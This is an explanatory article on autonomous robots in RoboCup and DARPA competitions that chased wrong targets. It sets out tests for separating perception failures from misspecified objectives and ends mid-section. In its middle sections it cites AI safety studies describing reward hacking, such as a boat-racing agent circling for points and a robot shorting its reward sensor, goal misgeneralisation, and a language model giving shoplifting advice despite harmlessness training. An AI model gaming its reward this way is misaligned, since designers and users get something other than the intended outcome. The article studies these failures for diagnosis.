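# Robots that pursued the wrong target: what RoboCup and DARPA failure records show

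## The competitions, their failure records and what counts as a wrong target

Robotics competitions give autonomous robots a task in public, under rules their builders did not choose. Many builders later publish accounts of what went wrong, and some of these accounts describe robots that moved well enough but pursued the wrong target. One such account comes from RoboCup, an international group of competitions that includes football matches between autonomous humanoid robots. At RoboCup 2025 in Salvador, Brazil, the NUbots team from the University of Newcastle, Australia, finished third in KidSize, the class for small humanoids (RoboCup Humanoid League, *Schedule and Results RC-HL 2025*, 2025).

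*Debriefs*, the team's own account of the tournament by Sims, Paye and colleagues, records that the vision software mistook shoes for balls and detected many balls where there were none. The team's remedy for the shoes was to add them to the training images. Under localisation, the robot's estimate of its own position, *Debriefs* records that robots often walked into the referee's table and that the estimate was sometimes "wildly off the field". It also counts five wins, and says that the object-detection network worked well and that localisation worked reasonably well most of the time.

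The robots could have had these faults and still finished third. Bailey, Brooker and colleagues (2026) explained in *The NUbots Team Description Paper 2026* that walking fairly stably in a straight line was often enough to beat struggling teams or an empty field. Three matches in the round of 16 did not take place, because some teams advanced directly to the quarterfinals. Third place is therefore weak evidence that the robots located the ball reliably.

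### From the camera to the kick

A robot's target is the object, place or state at which it directs its current behaviour. A target is wrong if it differs from the one the designers intended, whatever the cause. Finding the cause means following the software in the order it runs. *Overview*, by Sims, Murtagh and O'Brien, diagrams that order for the NUbots robots, and the team's *Software Survey 2026* describes most of the stages in more detail.

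1. Detection. Two neural networks search the camera images for balls, goals, other robots and field markings. The team runs both so that one can cover for the other. A false positive, which is a detection of something that is not there or of the wrong kind of thing, enters here. The shoe is an example.

2. Placing the object on the field. The software converts a position in the image into a position on the ground, and for this it needs to know where the camera is and which way it points. It works that out from the angles of the robot's joints. In 2025 a slightly loose neck mounting made the head wobble during walking, and the calculation took no account of the wobble. Bailey and colleagues reported that this worsened localisation. The same fault could put a genuine ball in the wrong place.

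3. State estimate. This is the robot's running belief about its own position and the positions of things around it. NUbots robots track their own steps, then correct the result by shifting the estimated position until the field lines they expect to see lie as close as possible to the lines they do see. If the estimate is wrong, a robot can set off for a spot on the field and arrive at a table. If it is a flipped pose, the mirror image of the true position on a symmetric field, the robot's own goal becomes the one to attack.

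4. Choice of target. The strategy software takes the estimated positions and the state of play, as the referee's software transmits it, and selects a behaviour such as walking to the ball or kicking to goal. A target can be wrong at this stage even when every belief is correct. During throw-ins in 2025, NUbots robots often touched the ball when they should have waited.

5. Action. The software plans a path, turns it into steps and commands the motors. A robot that falls on its way to the real ball has failed, but its target was right.

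Stronger teams' software works in much the same order. B-Human's *Architecture* describes the software of the team that won RoboCup's middle-size humanoid division in 2026. One process extracts detections from the camera images, a second combines them with motion data into a model of the surroundings and decides what to do, and a third drives the joints. Images arrive 60 times a second and joint commands go out 500 times a second, so the robot has many chances to correct a wrong target. But head tracking can make a wrong target harder to correct. A NUbots robot turns its head to follow a ball once its software has detected one, and searches more widely only after losing it. If the software mistakes a shoe for a ball, the robot can therefore keep its camera on the shoe and the real ball out of view.

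Most of the faults in the list are competence failures, in which the robot has the right objective but perceives, estimates, plans or moves wrongly. In an objective misspecification, the reward, score or rule given to the robot ranks unwanted behaviour above wanted behaviour. For example, a robot whose only instruction is to go to the ball will do so even during a throw-in. The throw-in faults in the list are harder to classify because Bailey and colleagues described the robots as lacking proper behaviour for such moments, which could mean a missing rule or an unfinished skill.

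Faults at different stages can also produce the same outward behaviour. The NUbots members listed the collision with the referee's table under localisation, so they evidently blamed the state estimate. A robot could just as well have walked into the table because it was following a phantom ball or failed to avoid an obstacle. The debrief contains no log or image that would let an outsider check the team's judgement.

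### Four competitions and how they score

RoboCup football has the simplest objective, which is to score more goals than the other side. Until 2025 humanoid robots played in two separate competitions. Many teams in the Humanoid League, including NUbots, designed their own robots, while every team in the Standard Platform League programmed the same model. In *Re-Imagining RoboCup*, Visser announced the merger as president of the RoboCup Federation, to unite the advances of all the soccer leagues in humanoid football. The resulting Humanoid Soccer League played its first tournament in Incheon, South Korea, in the summer of 2026. According to its *Call for Participation*, the league has three divisions by height and weight, with up to seven robots a side in the division for the smallest. In records from before the merger, a fault in a home-built robot, such as a loose neck, may be peculiar to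 one team, whereas a fault in the shared model could affect a whole league.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the other three competitions. In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, driverless cars carried out simulated supply missions on the streets of a disused air base in California. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Urban Challenge* (2006) describes the task as driving 60 miles through traffic in under six hours without breaking traffic laws. DARPA's archived account of the event lists 89 applicants, 11 finalists and six finishers. Thirty human-driven cars provided traffic, and a chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed each robot. Teams received their list of checkpoints five minutes before the start. Officials scored elapsed time and driving infractions. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that 150 officials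 judged the races with the California Driver Handbook in hand.

The Robotics Challenge was a response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which showed the need for robots that could enter places too dangerous for people. At the finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks worth one point each, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) reports that 23 teams competed and 19 scored. Three teams earned all eight points, and the Korean team KAIST won because it was the fastest of them, finishing in 44 minutes.

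These robots were only partly autonomous. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that human operators chose targets by marking regions in camera images and laser scans, and that many robots then refined the location themselves. A wrong target in this competition could therefore also come from the operator.

In the Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and manikins representing survivors. According to DARPA's *SubT*, a report earned one point if it named the right type of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. Each team had a fixed number of reports, to discourage false positives. Reporting a backpack that wasn't there used up one of these reports, whereas a football robot that detects a ball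 that isn't there loses some time and perhaps a goal.

### What each kind of record can establish

A team debrief is an account, written after a competition, of what failed and why. Its writers were present, and they write largely for future team members. The NUbots began the practice after the 2019 tournament, when members resolved to record in the team handbook what had gone wrong and what to do next. Members have since been frank about embarrassing causes. In 2021, for example, the localisation software mistook every goalpost for an opponent's because of code that the team tentatively dated to before 2015. Debriefs from successive years can also show that a fault persists. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, the team recorded trouble with robots mistaking one half of the field for the other. But entries are often only a few words long and don't specify the time, match or robot.

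Team description papers cover some of the same material, but the Humanoid Soccer League uses them in deciding who may compete. It requires returning teams to include lessons learned, and two members of its technical committee and two other applicant teams review each application. Laue, who has taken part in the competitions since 2000, noted in *RoboCup* that such reports generally do not count as scientific papers and are not peer reviewed. A team trying to qualify has some reason to focus on problems it can present as nearly solved, and it has four pages. Bailey and colleagues did not mention shoes or phantom balls, but they did explain the effect of the wobbling neck, which the debrief lists only as a hardware fault. A reader with both documents could suspect that the neck sent robots into the referee's table, but the team did not make that connection in either, and only a log from the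 robot could confirm it.

Winners' papers are usually fuller, and some, including B-Human's "champion papers", do pass peer review. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025), a typical example, describes the design and experiments behind ARTEMIS, the 2024 champion among adult-sized robots. Such a paper is good evidence of how a successful robot worked but weaker evidence of why it won, since a losing team may have used the same methods and published nothing.

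Joint log analyses are the best records for establishing a cause. When the MIT and Cornell cars collided during the Urban Challenge, DARPA reported in a sentence or two that they bumped sides at low speed while trying to share a lane. Members of both teams then wrote a journal article together, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008). Logs from both vehicles let investigators compare what each car had detected with what was there, and two teams with different interests have to agree on the account. However, such an analysis takes a lot of work and covers only one incident, which cannot show how common its causes are.

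Atkeson and colleagues took a wider but shallower approach. They asked the Robotics Challenge teams to report voluntarily what had caused falls, failed tasks, delays and operator errors, and they reviewed the videos themselves. This let them test explanations across teams. They found that operator errors explained a large share of the failures, but found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast. They had also competed, and they said the study was partly motivated by a dispute between their own Carnegie Mellon team and another over whether haste had caused the other team's robot to fall. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to what other teams admitted against their own interest than to the researchers' comparisons between robots.

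Rulebooks are the standard for judging whether a target was wrong, because they set out what the organisers wanted. The RoboCup Humanoid League's *RoboCup Soccer Humanoid League Laws of the Game 2023/2024* (2024) marks additions in magenta and strikes through deletions, so a reader can check which rule applied in that season. Rulebooks don't show what objective a team actually programmed or trained into its robot, so one also needs the code, the reward function or the team's description of them.

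Organisers' accounts are useful for dates, scores and procedures, but even these details need checking. According to DARPA's archived page on the Urban Challenge, Stanford's car Junior crossed the line first, at 1:43 pm, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss followed a minute later. According to DARPA's current page, Boss finished at 1:43 pm and Junior nineteen minutes later.

Video shows what a robot did but not what it had detected or estimated. Falls are also easier to spot in video than wrong targets, because a robot walking steadily towards the wrong place can look as though it is working. Atkeson and colleagues complained that the most-watched records of the Robotics Challenge were compilations of falls. DARPA's own compilation drew 140,000 views in its first month, and *IEEE Spectrum*'s drew 1.4 million. Viewers would also have had little idea how much people were steering the robots. Robohub's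 *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* pointed out that the runs involved a good deal of remote operation.

### Why there are so few failure rates

Most of these biases affect which failures become public. Successful teams have more reason to write papers, and voluntary reports come only from those willing to give them. The Humanoid Soccer League publishes application papers only from teams that qualify, so its collection has none from teams whose robots performed too badly to be admitted.

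Even an honest and complete list of faults is not enough to calculate a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. The records seldom include the second number. "Many phantom balls" could mean many per minute, per match or per camera image, and these are very different rates. Suppose a detector examines 60 images a second, the rate at which B-Human's robots receive them, and wrongly reports a ball in one image out of 10,000. That error rate would be excellent on a test set, but on the field it would give each robot a phantom ball about every three minutes, unless later software filtered it out. A team could therefore fairly write both that its network worked well and that phantom balls were a nuisance.

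Some competition figures come closer to a rate. DARPA reported that robots struck only one traffic vehicle during eight days of qualifying for the Urban Challenge, but did not say how often robots encountered traffic vehicles. For the Robotics Challenge, 23 teams with eight tasks on each of two days would make at most 368 attempts, and the true number is lower because many robots never reached the later tasks. The Subterranean Challenge results give the proportion of false reports directly, because each team submitted a limited number of reports and the organisers marked every one right or wrong. They do not give the number of false detections that teams discarded before reporting.

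Football teams could in principle count wrong targets from their own logs, but logging uses computing power that the robot needs to play. In 2021 NUbots lost possibly valuable data when log files filled the available space. After the 2024 tournament, the team still listed data logging during games as something to get working, and attributed the problem to computation. Bailey and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the computer was close to its limit.

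Match results do not show how often robots pursued the wrong target. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026) lists NUbots in joint last place among 18 teams in the Small Division, with one win and one goal in six matches, but does not show whether its robots chased shoes more often than the year before or met better opponents. Two entries in the league's research contest that year, including the winner, were systems for analysing matches. Footage from cameras beside the field could show how often a robot approaches something other than the ball, but finding out whether a detection, an estimate or a rule caused each approach would still require the robot's own log.

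## How to tell a competence failure from a misspecified objective

A robot that heads for the wrong place may have misread its surroundings, or it may have done what its reward or rules favoured. An investigator can usually tell which by applying three tests in order.

1. True-state replay: rerun the robot's decision software on the logged incident with its false beliefs corrected. If the software now chooses the intended target, the failure was one of competence.
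2. Scoring: score the observed and the intended behaviour under the written objective, using the true positions and events. If the observed behaviour ranks higher, the objective is misspecified.
3. Planning or learned goal: if the beliefs and the objective were both right and the target was still wrong, find out whether the software planned badly or had learned a goal that differs from its reward.

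A robot can have more than one of these faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI system can have an imperfect objective and also generalise badly from it. An investigator who finds a false belief should therefore still score the objective if the reward or the rules are available.

### Test 1: true-state replay

The reasoning behind the replay comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sorts AI accidents by where the design process went wrong. In the first kind, the designer specifies the wrong objective, so even perfect learning from unlimited data leads to harm. In the second, the designer can judge behaviour correctly but it is impractical to do so often, and the system extrapolates badly from a few judgements. In the third, the objective is right and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect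 beliefs, but it has learned from poor data or uses too crude a model. A replay gives the system perfect beliefs to test whether it then behaves correctly.

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) draws a similar line between motives and knowledge, defining an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what the person wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned but badly informed. Similarly, a robot that shoots at its own goal because it has the ends of the field reversed is trying to hit the opponents' goal but is wrong about which one that is.

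However, Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise and noted that alignment becomes hard to discuss for systems with very low capabilities. A football robot that picks from a list of hand-written behaviours has no motives to examine. The replay avoids this difficulty because it requires only the robot's decisions.

The investigator first reruns the software with the logged beliefs unchanged. If the rerun does not reproduce the wrong target, the replay is missing something, and a corrected run would prove nothing. If it does, the investigator replaces the beliefs with true values one at a time, for example the robot's own position, then the ball's, then the other robots'. If correcting one belief restores the intended target, that belief was at fault. If no single correction does, combinations are worth trying, since a robot may need to know both its own position and the ball's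 to choose correctly.

All this requires the robot's exact code and settings, a log of everything that reached the decision software (including the referee's messages), and a record of the true state from another source, such as a camera beside the field. A replay also needs to reproduce the software's timing. Sims and colleagues recorded that in the simulated RoboCup of 2021, the NUbots walking software ran more often than the path planner, which ran more often than the strategy. When the referee's software changed the state of play, a robot kept walking for many cycles before its strategy reacted. A replay that ran the strategy once, with a corrected state estimate, would produce the right target and miss this fault.

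Replay is harder if a single neural network turns camera images directly into movements, because the log contains no separate beliefs to correct. The investigator has to change the input instead, perhaps by staging the scene again without the shoe. This can show that the shoe caused the robot's movement, but not whether the network mistook the shoe for a ball or had learned to approach shoes. The third test addresses that question.

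### Test 2: score both behaviours

A written objective is misspecified if it scores the observed behaviour higher than the intended behaviour, but the designers would do the opposite if they could judge both themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar pair of evaluations for AI systems in general. It also warns against automatically blaming the objective, since a failure may arise in specification, learning, execution or an interaction between them.

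Suppose designers give a robot 100 points for a goal and, to speed up learning, 1 point for each touch of the ball. Rewarding intermediate steps like this is called reward shaping. A training episode ends when the robot scores or time runs out. A robot that dribbles upfield with ten touches and scores after 20 seconds earns 110 points. A robot that stands beside the ball and taps it three times a second earns 60 points in 20 seconds and 180 in a minute. If episodes last at most 20 seconds, scoring earns more, but if they last a minute, tapping does. An investigator comparing the two behaviors therefore has to use the time limit from training, along with any discount on later rewards.

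The score must also be based on what happened, not on what the robot detected. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) showed how easily the two diverge. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the paper's model, each situation has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the system observes. The model covers both faulty sensors and badly written rewards, because a system trained on the wrong reward learns the wrong thing whatever caused the error.

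An engineer who has to repair the robot needs to know the cause of the failure, and scoring with the true state reveals it. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Circling would still score higher than finishing if the true events were scored, so the designers need a different reward. In another example, an imaginary house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Standing in the shower would earn nothing if the true events were scored, so the reward can stay as it is, but the sensor needs protection. If a football robot collects points for touching a shoe because its onboard software counts the touches as ball contacts, those points aren't evidence of a bad reward, since the true number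 of ball contacts is zero.

Everitt and colleagues also proved that a robot cannot work this out from its own rewards without some assumption about the corruption. A situation truly worth 0.9, with a sensor that reports 0.9, looks the same to the robot as one truly worth 0.1, with a sensor that inverts the scale and also reports 0.9. If every situation has such a double, the robot has the same experience in two worlds with opposite true rewards, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. They measured performance by regret, the true reward a policy misses compared with the best possible policy, and showed that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

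An investigator who has only the robot's own log is in much the same position. Everitt and colleagues' remedy was to let the system learn about a situation from several sources. If at most q of these are unreliable, reports from more than 2q of them always contain a correct majority. If an investigator assumes that at most one source is wrong, two that agree must be right, and a third is needed only if they disagree. A robot, a teammate and a fixed camera could be the three sources. However, two robots with the same software can make the same mistake, so they count as one source when checking for errors in that software.

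Scoring requires a record of events and the version of the reward function or rules that the robot used. A good video can be a sufficient record, so this test is often possible when a replay is not. Many football robots have no single score, so the rules about which behaviour takes precedence serve as the written objective. In the NUbots throw-ins, the objective was misspecified if it lacked an instruction to wait, but if the instruction existed and never took effect, the fault was in execution.

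### Test 3: bad planning or a learned goal

If the first two tests don't explain why a robot with hand-written software pursued the wrong target, that suggests a planning fault. The most useful log lists the options the planner evaluated and the value it assigned to each. If the intended option is missing, the search was too narrow. If the option is listed but its value is too low, the planner predicted its outcome badly. If it has the highest value but the robot did something else, there is a bug in a later step.

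Learned software allows another explanation, goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which a system chooses its actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a video-game character that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level and still ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere. They wrote that the training has to be varied enough to produce robust skills, and that some other feature has to accompany the intended goal during training but not afterwards. An investigator can look for such a feature in the training data. For example, the ball might always lie in front of the same goal.

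Langosco and colleagues also explained how this differs from a misspecified reward. Behaviour that exploits a bad reward scores highly on it, whereas a policy that has misgeneralised its goal scores poorly because it is pursuing something else, which is why the scoring test comes first. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates the objective designers intend, the one they write down, and the one that best describes what the system does. Misspecification is a gap between the intended and written objectives, and goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the written objective and the system's behaviour.

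Low reward alone doesn't show that a robot pursued the wrong goal, because a robot that falls over also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore defined goal misgeneralisation as low reward combined with a path that looks goal-directed. They compared how probable the path would be for an agent pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it would be under many fixed movement rules that have no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck after its starting position changed. They acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so it would be of little direct use on a football field.

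Their definition could also include a robot that learned the right objective. For example, a robot with a flipped pose walks purposefully towards its own goal and scores badly, so it could meet the definition. Shah and colleagues' version is stricter because it requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. A robot that cannot tell the two ends of the field apart arguably fails that requirement. True-state replay settles the question more directly, so it is worth doing before looking for a learned objective.

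A single incident rarely identifies a learned goal, because many goals could produce the same path. The investigator needs the saved policy, a description of its training conditions and reward, and a way to run it repeatedly while changing one condition at a time. Even researchers with access to a system can lack some of this. Shah and colleagues discussed a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. They could not decide whether this was goal misgeneralisation, because the people who rated its answers during training might have preferred helpful answers to harmless ones, in which case the training signal itself was at fault.

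### When the logs are missing

Most competition records contain none of this material, so investigators usually have to rely on weaker evidence and should report either a probable cause or none.

The most informative sign is whether the robot changes course when it gets better information. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2014), in *RoboCup 2013 Humanoid Kidsize League Winner*, described a football robot that would attack its own goal after its pose estimate flipped, and a correction that used the goalkeeper's sighting of the ball. If a robot turns round after such a correction, a competence failure is much more likely than a misspecified objective. If it carries on, we can conclude little, because its software may ignore teammates' reports or the report may also have been wrong.

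The pattern of errors also helps distinguish the two. A robot with a flipped pose estimate should approach the ball normally, since it sees the ball relative to itself, but take up mirror-image positions before kick-off and shoot at the wrong end. Behaviour that exploits a reward should continue in good light with the ball in plain view, and more training will usually make it more efficient. Whether a robot mistakes a shoe for a ball should depend on the shoe, the distance and the lighting. None of these signs is decisive, because a robot may have two faults at once or a bug may happen to produce the same pattern.

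A successful repair is also evidence of what caused the failure. If a team adds pictures of shoes to the training images, changes nothing else, and the robot stops following shoes in the same test scene, the detector was probably responsible. But teams usually change many things between tournaments, so an improvement from one year to the next shows very little about which change caused it.

Investigators can also rebuild an incident in a simulator from video and a surviving copy of the code. This can show that a proposed cause could have produced the behaviour, but it does not rule out other causes. Without the original log, investigators cannot check that the simulated robot's internal state matched the real one's.

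### The case for looking outside the robot

Specialists in system safety, who study how machines, people and organisations together cause accidents, have a serious objection to this procedure, which sorts failures by the faulty part inside the robot. They argue that many of these failures are flaws in requirements, the statements of what a system must do and under what conditions, and that the sorting can hide this.

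The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in 1999, shows how a true-state replay can mislead engineers. According to Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the craft was most likely lost because its software mistook a false signal for a landing. The touchdown sensors in its legs gave the signal briefly as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that the sensors did this, but the software requirements did not mention it. At a height of 40 metres, the software shut down the engines because of the earlier signal, and the craft hit the ground at 22 metres a second. In a true-state replay, the software would receive correct data showing that the craft had not landed, the engines would keep running, and the investigator would record a competence failure in perception. That would be accurate, but it might lead engineers to look for a better sensor when the sensor had behaved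 as expected and the software had met its requirements.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) claims much more broadly that nearly all serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The book's most systematic evidence is a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and those the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Two spacecraft are a narrow basis for a general rule, but like football robots, they combine many parts built by different people.

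Labelling a failure can also end the investigation too early. In 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and its only change was meant to stop handlers forcing it. Two years later the same sequence of failures on another DC-10 killed 346 people near Paris. *Engineering a Safer World* also describes an airliner that turned towards the wrong radio beacon near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, after a pilot entered "R" instead of "ROZO". The book lists seven explanations for the wrong turn, including haste in the cockpit, inconsistent charts and the lack of an international standard. All seven are plausible, so the choice between them may depend more on the investigators than on the accident.

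*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) makes the same criticism of Amodei and colleagues' categories. It discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify her, which on its own looks like a competence failure, but US accident investigators attributed the crash to the company's inadequate safety culture. Managers could review recordings of their safety drivers but rarely did, and the driver that night was looking at a phone.

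On this view, a RoboCup robot mistaking a shoe for the ball would suggest that the requirement for its ball detector was incomplete. Referees and robot handlers walk on the field in every match, so a complete requirement would have covered their feet from the start. Adding shoes to the training images fixes that omission but doesn't help the team find others.

Different faults need different repairs, and the wrong repair can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that giving a planning system a better model of the world should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if its reward model is biased, the system will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a robot that earns points for tapping the ball would tap it more often with a better ball detector. A new reward would not help a robot with a flipped pose. More varied training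 is the first thing to try for a misgeneralised goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels.

System-safety engineers depend on a similar distinction. When Leveson argues that more reliable code does little for safety, she assumes that one can tell a coding error from a bad requirement. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a vehicle's intended functions are inadequate. It names both "insufficiencies of specification" and "performance insufficiencies".

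"Flawed requirements" can also become too broad to be useful, because almost any failure, including a fall on flat ground, could have had a requirement against it. The three tests are better for a team that has a match in two hours and needs to know which file to change. The system-safety view is more useful for a team deciding how to avoid the next failure, or an organiser judging whether a robot is safe near people. A sensible investigation would therefore run the tests first, then find out which requirement, review or trial should have exposed the fault, and record both answers.

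### Three cases worked through

The results in this table are based on how teams and designers described the behaviour, because no description includes a full replay. No case needs the third test, because the first two either explain the robot's choice or show that it came from a fixed rule.

| Case | True-state replay | Score under the written objective | Diagnosis | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
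| Own goal after a flipped pose | The robot attacks the correct goal | An own goal ranks below a goal | Competence failure in the state estimate | Localisation, for example by using a teammate's view of the ball |
| Robot rewarded for touching the ball | The robot still stays beside the ball | Repeated touches can rank above scoring | Objective misspecification | The reward |
| Old code that assumed every goalpost was the opponents' | The result depends on which belief the investigator corrects | An own goal ranks below a goal | Neither label fits well | The assumption, and the testing that let it survive |

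The goalpost case is hard to diagnose because the investigator has to decide what counts as a belief. If the replay gives the strategy software the robot's true position, the robot attacks the correct goal, and the diagnosis is a competence failure. But if the replay corrects only the detections, the localisation software receives every goalpost in the right place and the old code still treats each one as the opponents'. The position estimate is therefore still wrong, and the robot may still attack its own goal.

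The error was a false statement about the world that a programmer had written in advance. It functioned as a belief, but nothing the robot saw could change it. This doesn't fit well under competence failure, which suggests that the robot needed better perception, because even a perfect goalpost detector would have fed the same rule. The objective wasn't misspecified either, since it was to score in the opponents' goal.

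ISO 21448 has a more suitable category, which includes insufficient specification of individual electronic elements as well as of the whole vehicle. By analogy, the localisation code was a badly specified element in a robot whose overall objective was sound. From a system-safety view, it also matters why the code was still in use. Sims and colleagues recorded that the team had been unable to test its localisation software for many years. Leveson found a related weakness in the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which carried Ariane 4 software with functions the new rocket did not need. A short trial in which the football robot stood facing its own goal and reported its position would probably have exposed the assumption before the tournament.

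## Robots that chased the wrong object

RoboCup teams have reported robots that mistook shoes, robot feet and other objects for the ball. Most of these cases are competence failures, because the robots would have gone to the real ball if their software had located it correctly. The mistake begins in a camera image, but a robot walks after the wrong object only if a classifier, a filter and a final decision all fail to reject it.

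### How a football robot finds the ball

The software first picks out candidates, the parts of the image that could contain a ball, because examining the whole image closely would take too long. *B-Human 2016* (Röfer, Laue and Richter-Klug, 2016) describes robots that scanned each image along vertical lines, looking for gaps in the green of the field that were wide enough and contained enough white. The robots in *HULKs Team Research Report 2021* (Essig, Gleske and colleagues, 2021) instead used a grid of squares, each about as large as a ball would look at that distance. The software kept the squares that contained something other than turf or a field line.

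A classifier then accepts or rejects each candidate. The HULKs, a team from Hamburg, shrank every candidate square to 32 by 32 grey pixels and used a small neural network to reject those very unlikely to contain a ball. A second, more accurate network classified the rest, and a third calculated the ball's position and radius. B-Human's 2016 software instead compared the candidate's outline and size with those of a ball at that distance, then looked up its black-and-white pattern in a table of all the patterns the official ball can show.

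Some newer detectors combine these two steps. In *B-Human '26*, Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026) used one network to find balls and robots in the whole image. ARTEMIS, the 2024 adult-size champion, also checks what its network finds. According to *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer*, a ball must have enough green around it, be about the right size and lie no more than 0.3 metres above the ground. A shoe on the turf would pass the height check and probably the green check, so only the size check might reject it.

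Next, a filter combines detections over time. B-Human's robots use Kalman filters, which predict the ball's current position from its last position and speed, then shift that prediction towards the new detection. The robots maintain several hypotheses about the ball, some treating it as stationary and others as rolling, and act on the most probable.

Finally, the robots decide which of them should approach the ball. Among the HULKs, the robot that could reach the ball soonest became the striker. B-Human's robots make a similar comparison, but each one ignores any teammate whose reported ball does not match its own. Hasselbring and colleagues chose this rule because they would rather have two robots chasing than none. As a result, a robot that has mistaken a shoe for the ball can chase it even while a teammate is looking at the real ball, though the teammate can still go to the real one.

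### The end of the orange ball

Until 2015, the ball in the Standard Platform League was the only orange object on the field, so software could find it largely by colour. The league then made the field look more like an ordinary football field by replacing the yellow goals with white ones in 2015 and the orange ball with a black-and-white one in 2016. The field lines and the robots were also white, and the robots had round plastic parts and grey patches.

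Röfer, Laue and Richter-Klug reported that most games had previously had no false ball detections, but that the new ball led to several per game, even after all the checks on outline, size and pattern. B-Human's tracker had reacted to every detection, and the team now made it wait for several detections within a small area and a short time.

Some of the methods that helped the robots find real balls also made them detect false ones. A fast-rolling ball could fail the pattern check, so the software skipped that check for any candidate that had green all round it and matched a ball's outline well enough to rule out a penalty mark. On one dark indoor field, the robots had to accept poorer matches to see the ball at all. Röfer and colleagues found that the robots then detected more false balls, particularly in other robots' feet, which also have a lot of green around them.

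The same paper reports that referees at RoboCup 2016 penalised teams for robots leaving the field an average of 5.8 times per team per game. This is its closest figure to a rate of wrong targets, but it does not separate robots that chased a false ball outside the field from those that had lost track of their own position. B-Human received only two penalties for leaving the field in the whole competition, and used video and logs to trace both to human error.

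### False balls since the change

Better detectors have not ended the problem. In 2024 the NUbots' older detection network, the Visual Mesh, missed real balls and reported false ones, so the team fell back on a YOLO network, a widely used type of object detector. The team used a newer YOLO version in 2025, but the errors with shoes and phantom balls happened that year.

At RoboCup 2026, the Hamburg team's software repeatedly mistook its own robots' feet for balls because their silver metal looked like a football in the camera images, according to Bit-Bots' *World Cup in Incheon* (2026). Team members covered the feet with black tape, which greatly reduced the errors. They also collected new training images showing the mistake, retrained the network and switched to a better model, after which the problem disappeared.

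The tape is good evidence of the cause because it changed the feet but not the software. The team made several later changes, so it is harder to say which of them fixed the rest of the problem. A team can tape its own robots' feet but not the referee's shoes, so the NUbots' plan to add shoes to the training images was probably more practical for the shoes.

Neither team reported how many false balls it had per game. Recent laboratory measurements are more precise but mostly cover balls the robot failed to detect. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports that a robot detected a ball in its field of view 90% of the time at distances of up to 7 metres. In training, the researchers simulated errors in the ball's position with a standard deviation of 0.124d + 0.149, where d is the distance to the ball in metres. For a ball 5 metres away, that is about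 0.77 metres, enough to send a robot to the wrong spot even when it has detected the right object.

Röfer, Laue and colleagues (2019), in *B-Human 2019*, estimated false detections from match recordings without labelling the recordings by hand. They counted a detection as false if it disagreed with the team's shared estimate of the ball's position. They acknowledged that this misses some false balls, but it let them compare an old and a new detector on a lot of data. The method could also count a detection of the real ball as false if several robots mistook the same shoe for the ball.

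### The award-winning detector of 2025

Adding pictures of shoes or feet to a training set takes time because someone has to label them. Lin, Affinita and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce that work in *Self-supervised Feature Extraction for Enhanced Ball Detection on Soccer Robots*, which won the best paper award at the RoboCup 2025 symposium. The researchers, several of them from the SPQR team in Rome, used a large general-purpose detector to draw rough boxes around balls and robots in images from outdoor matches. After people corrected the boxes, the researchers released 10,000 labelled images.

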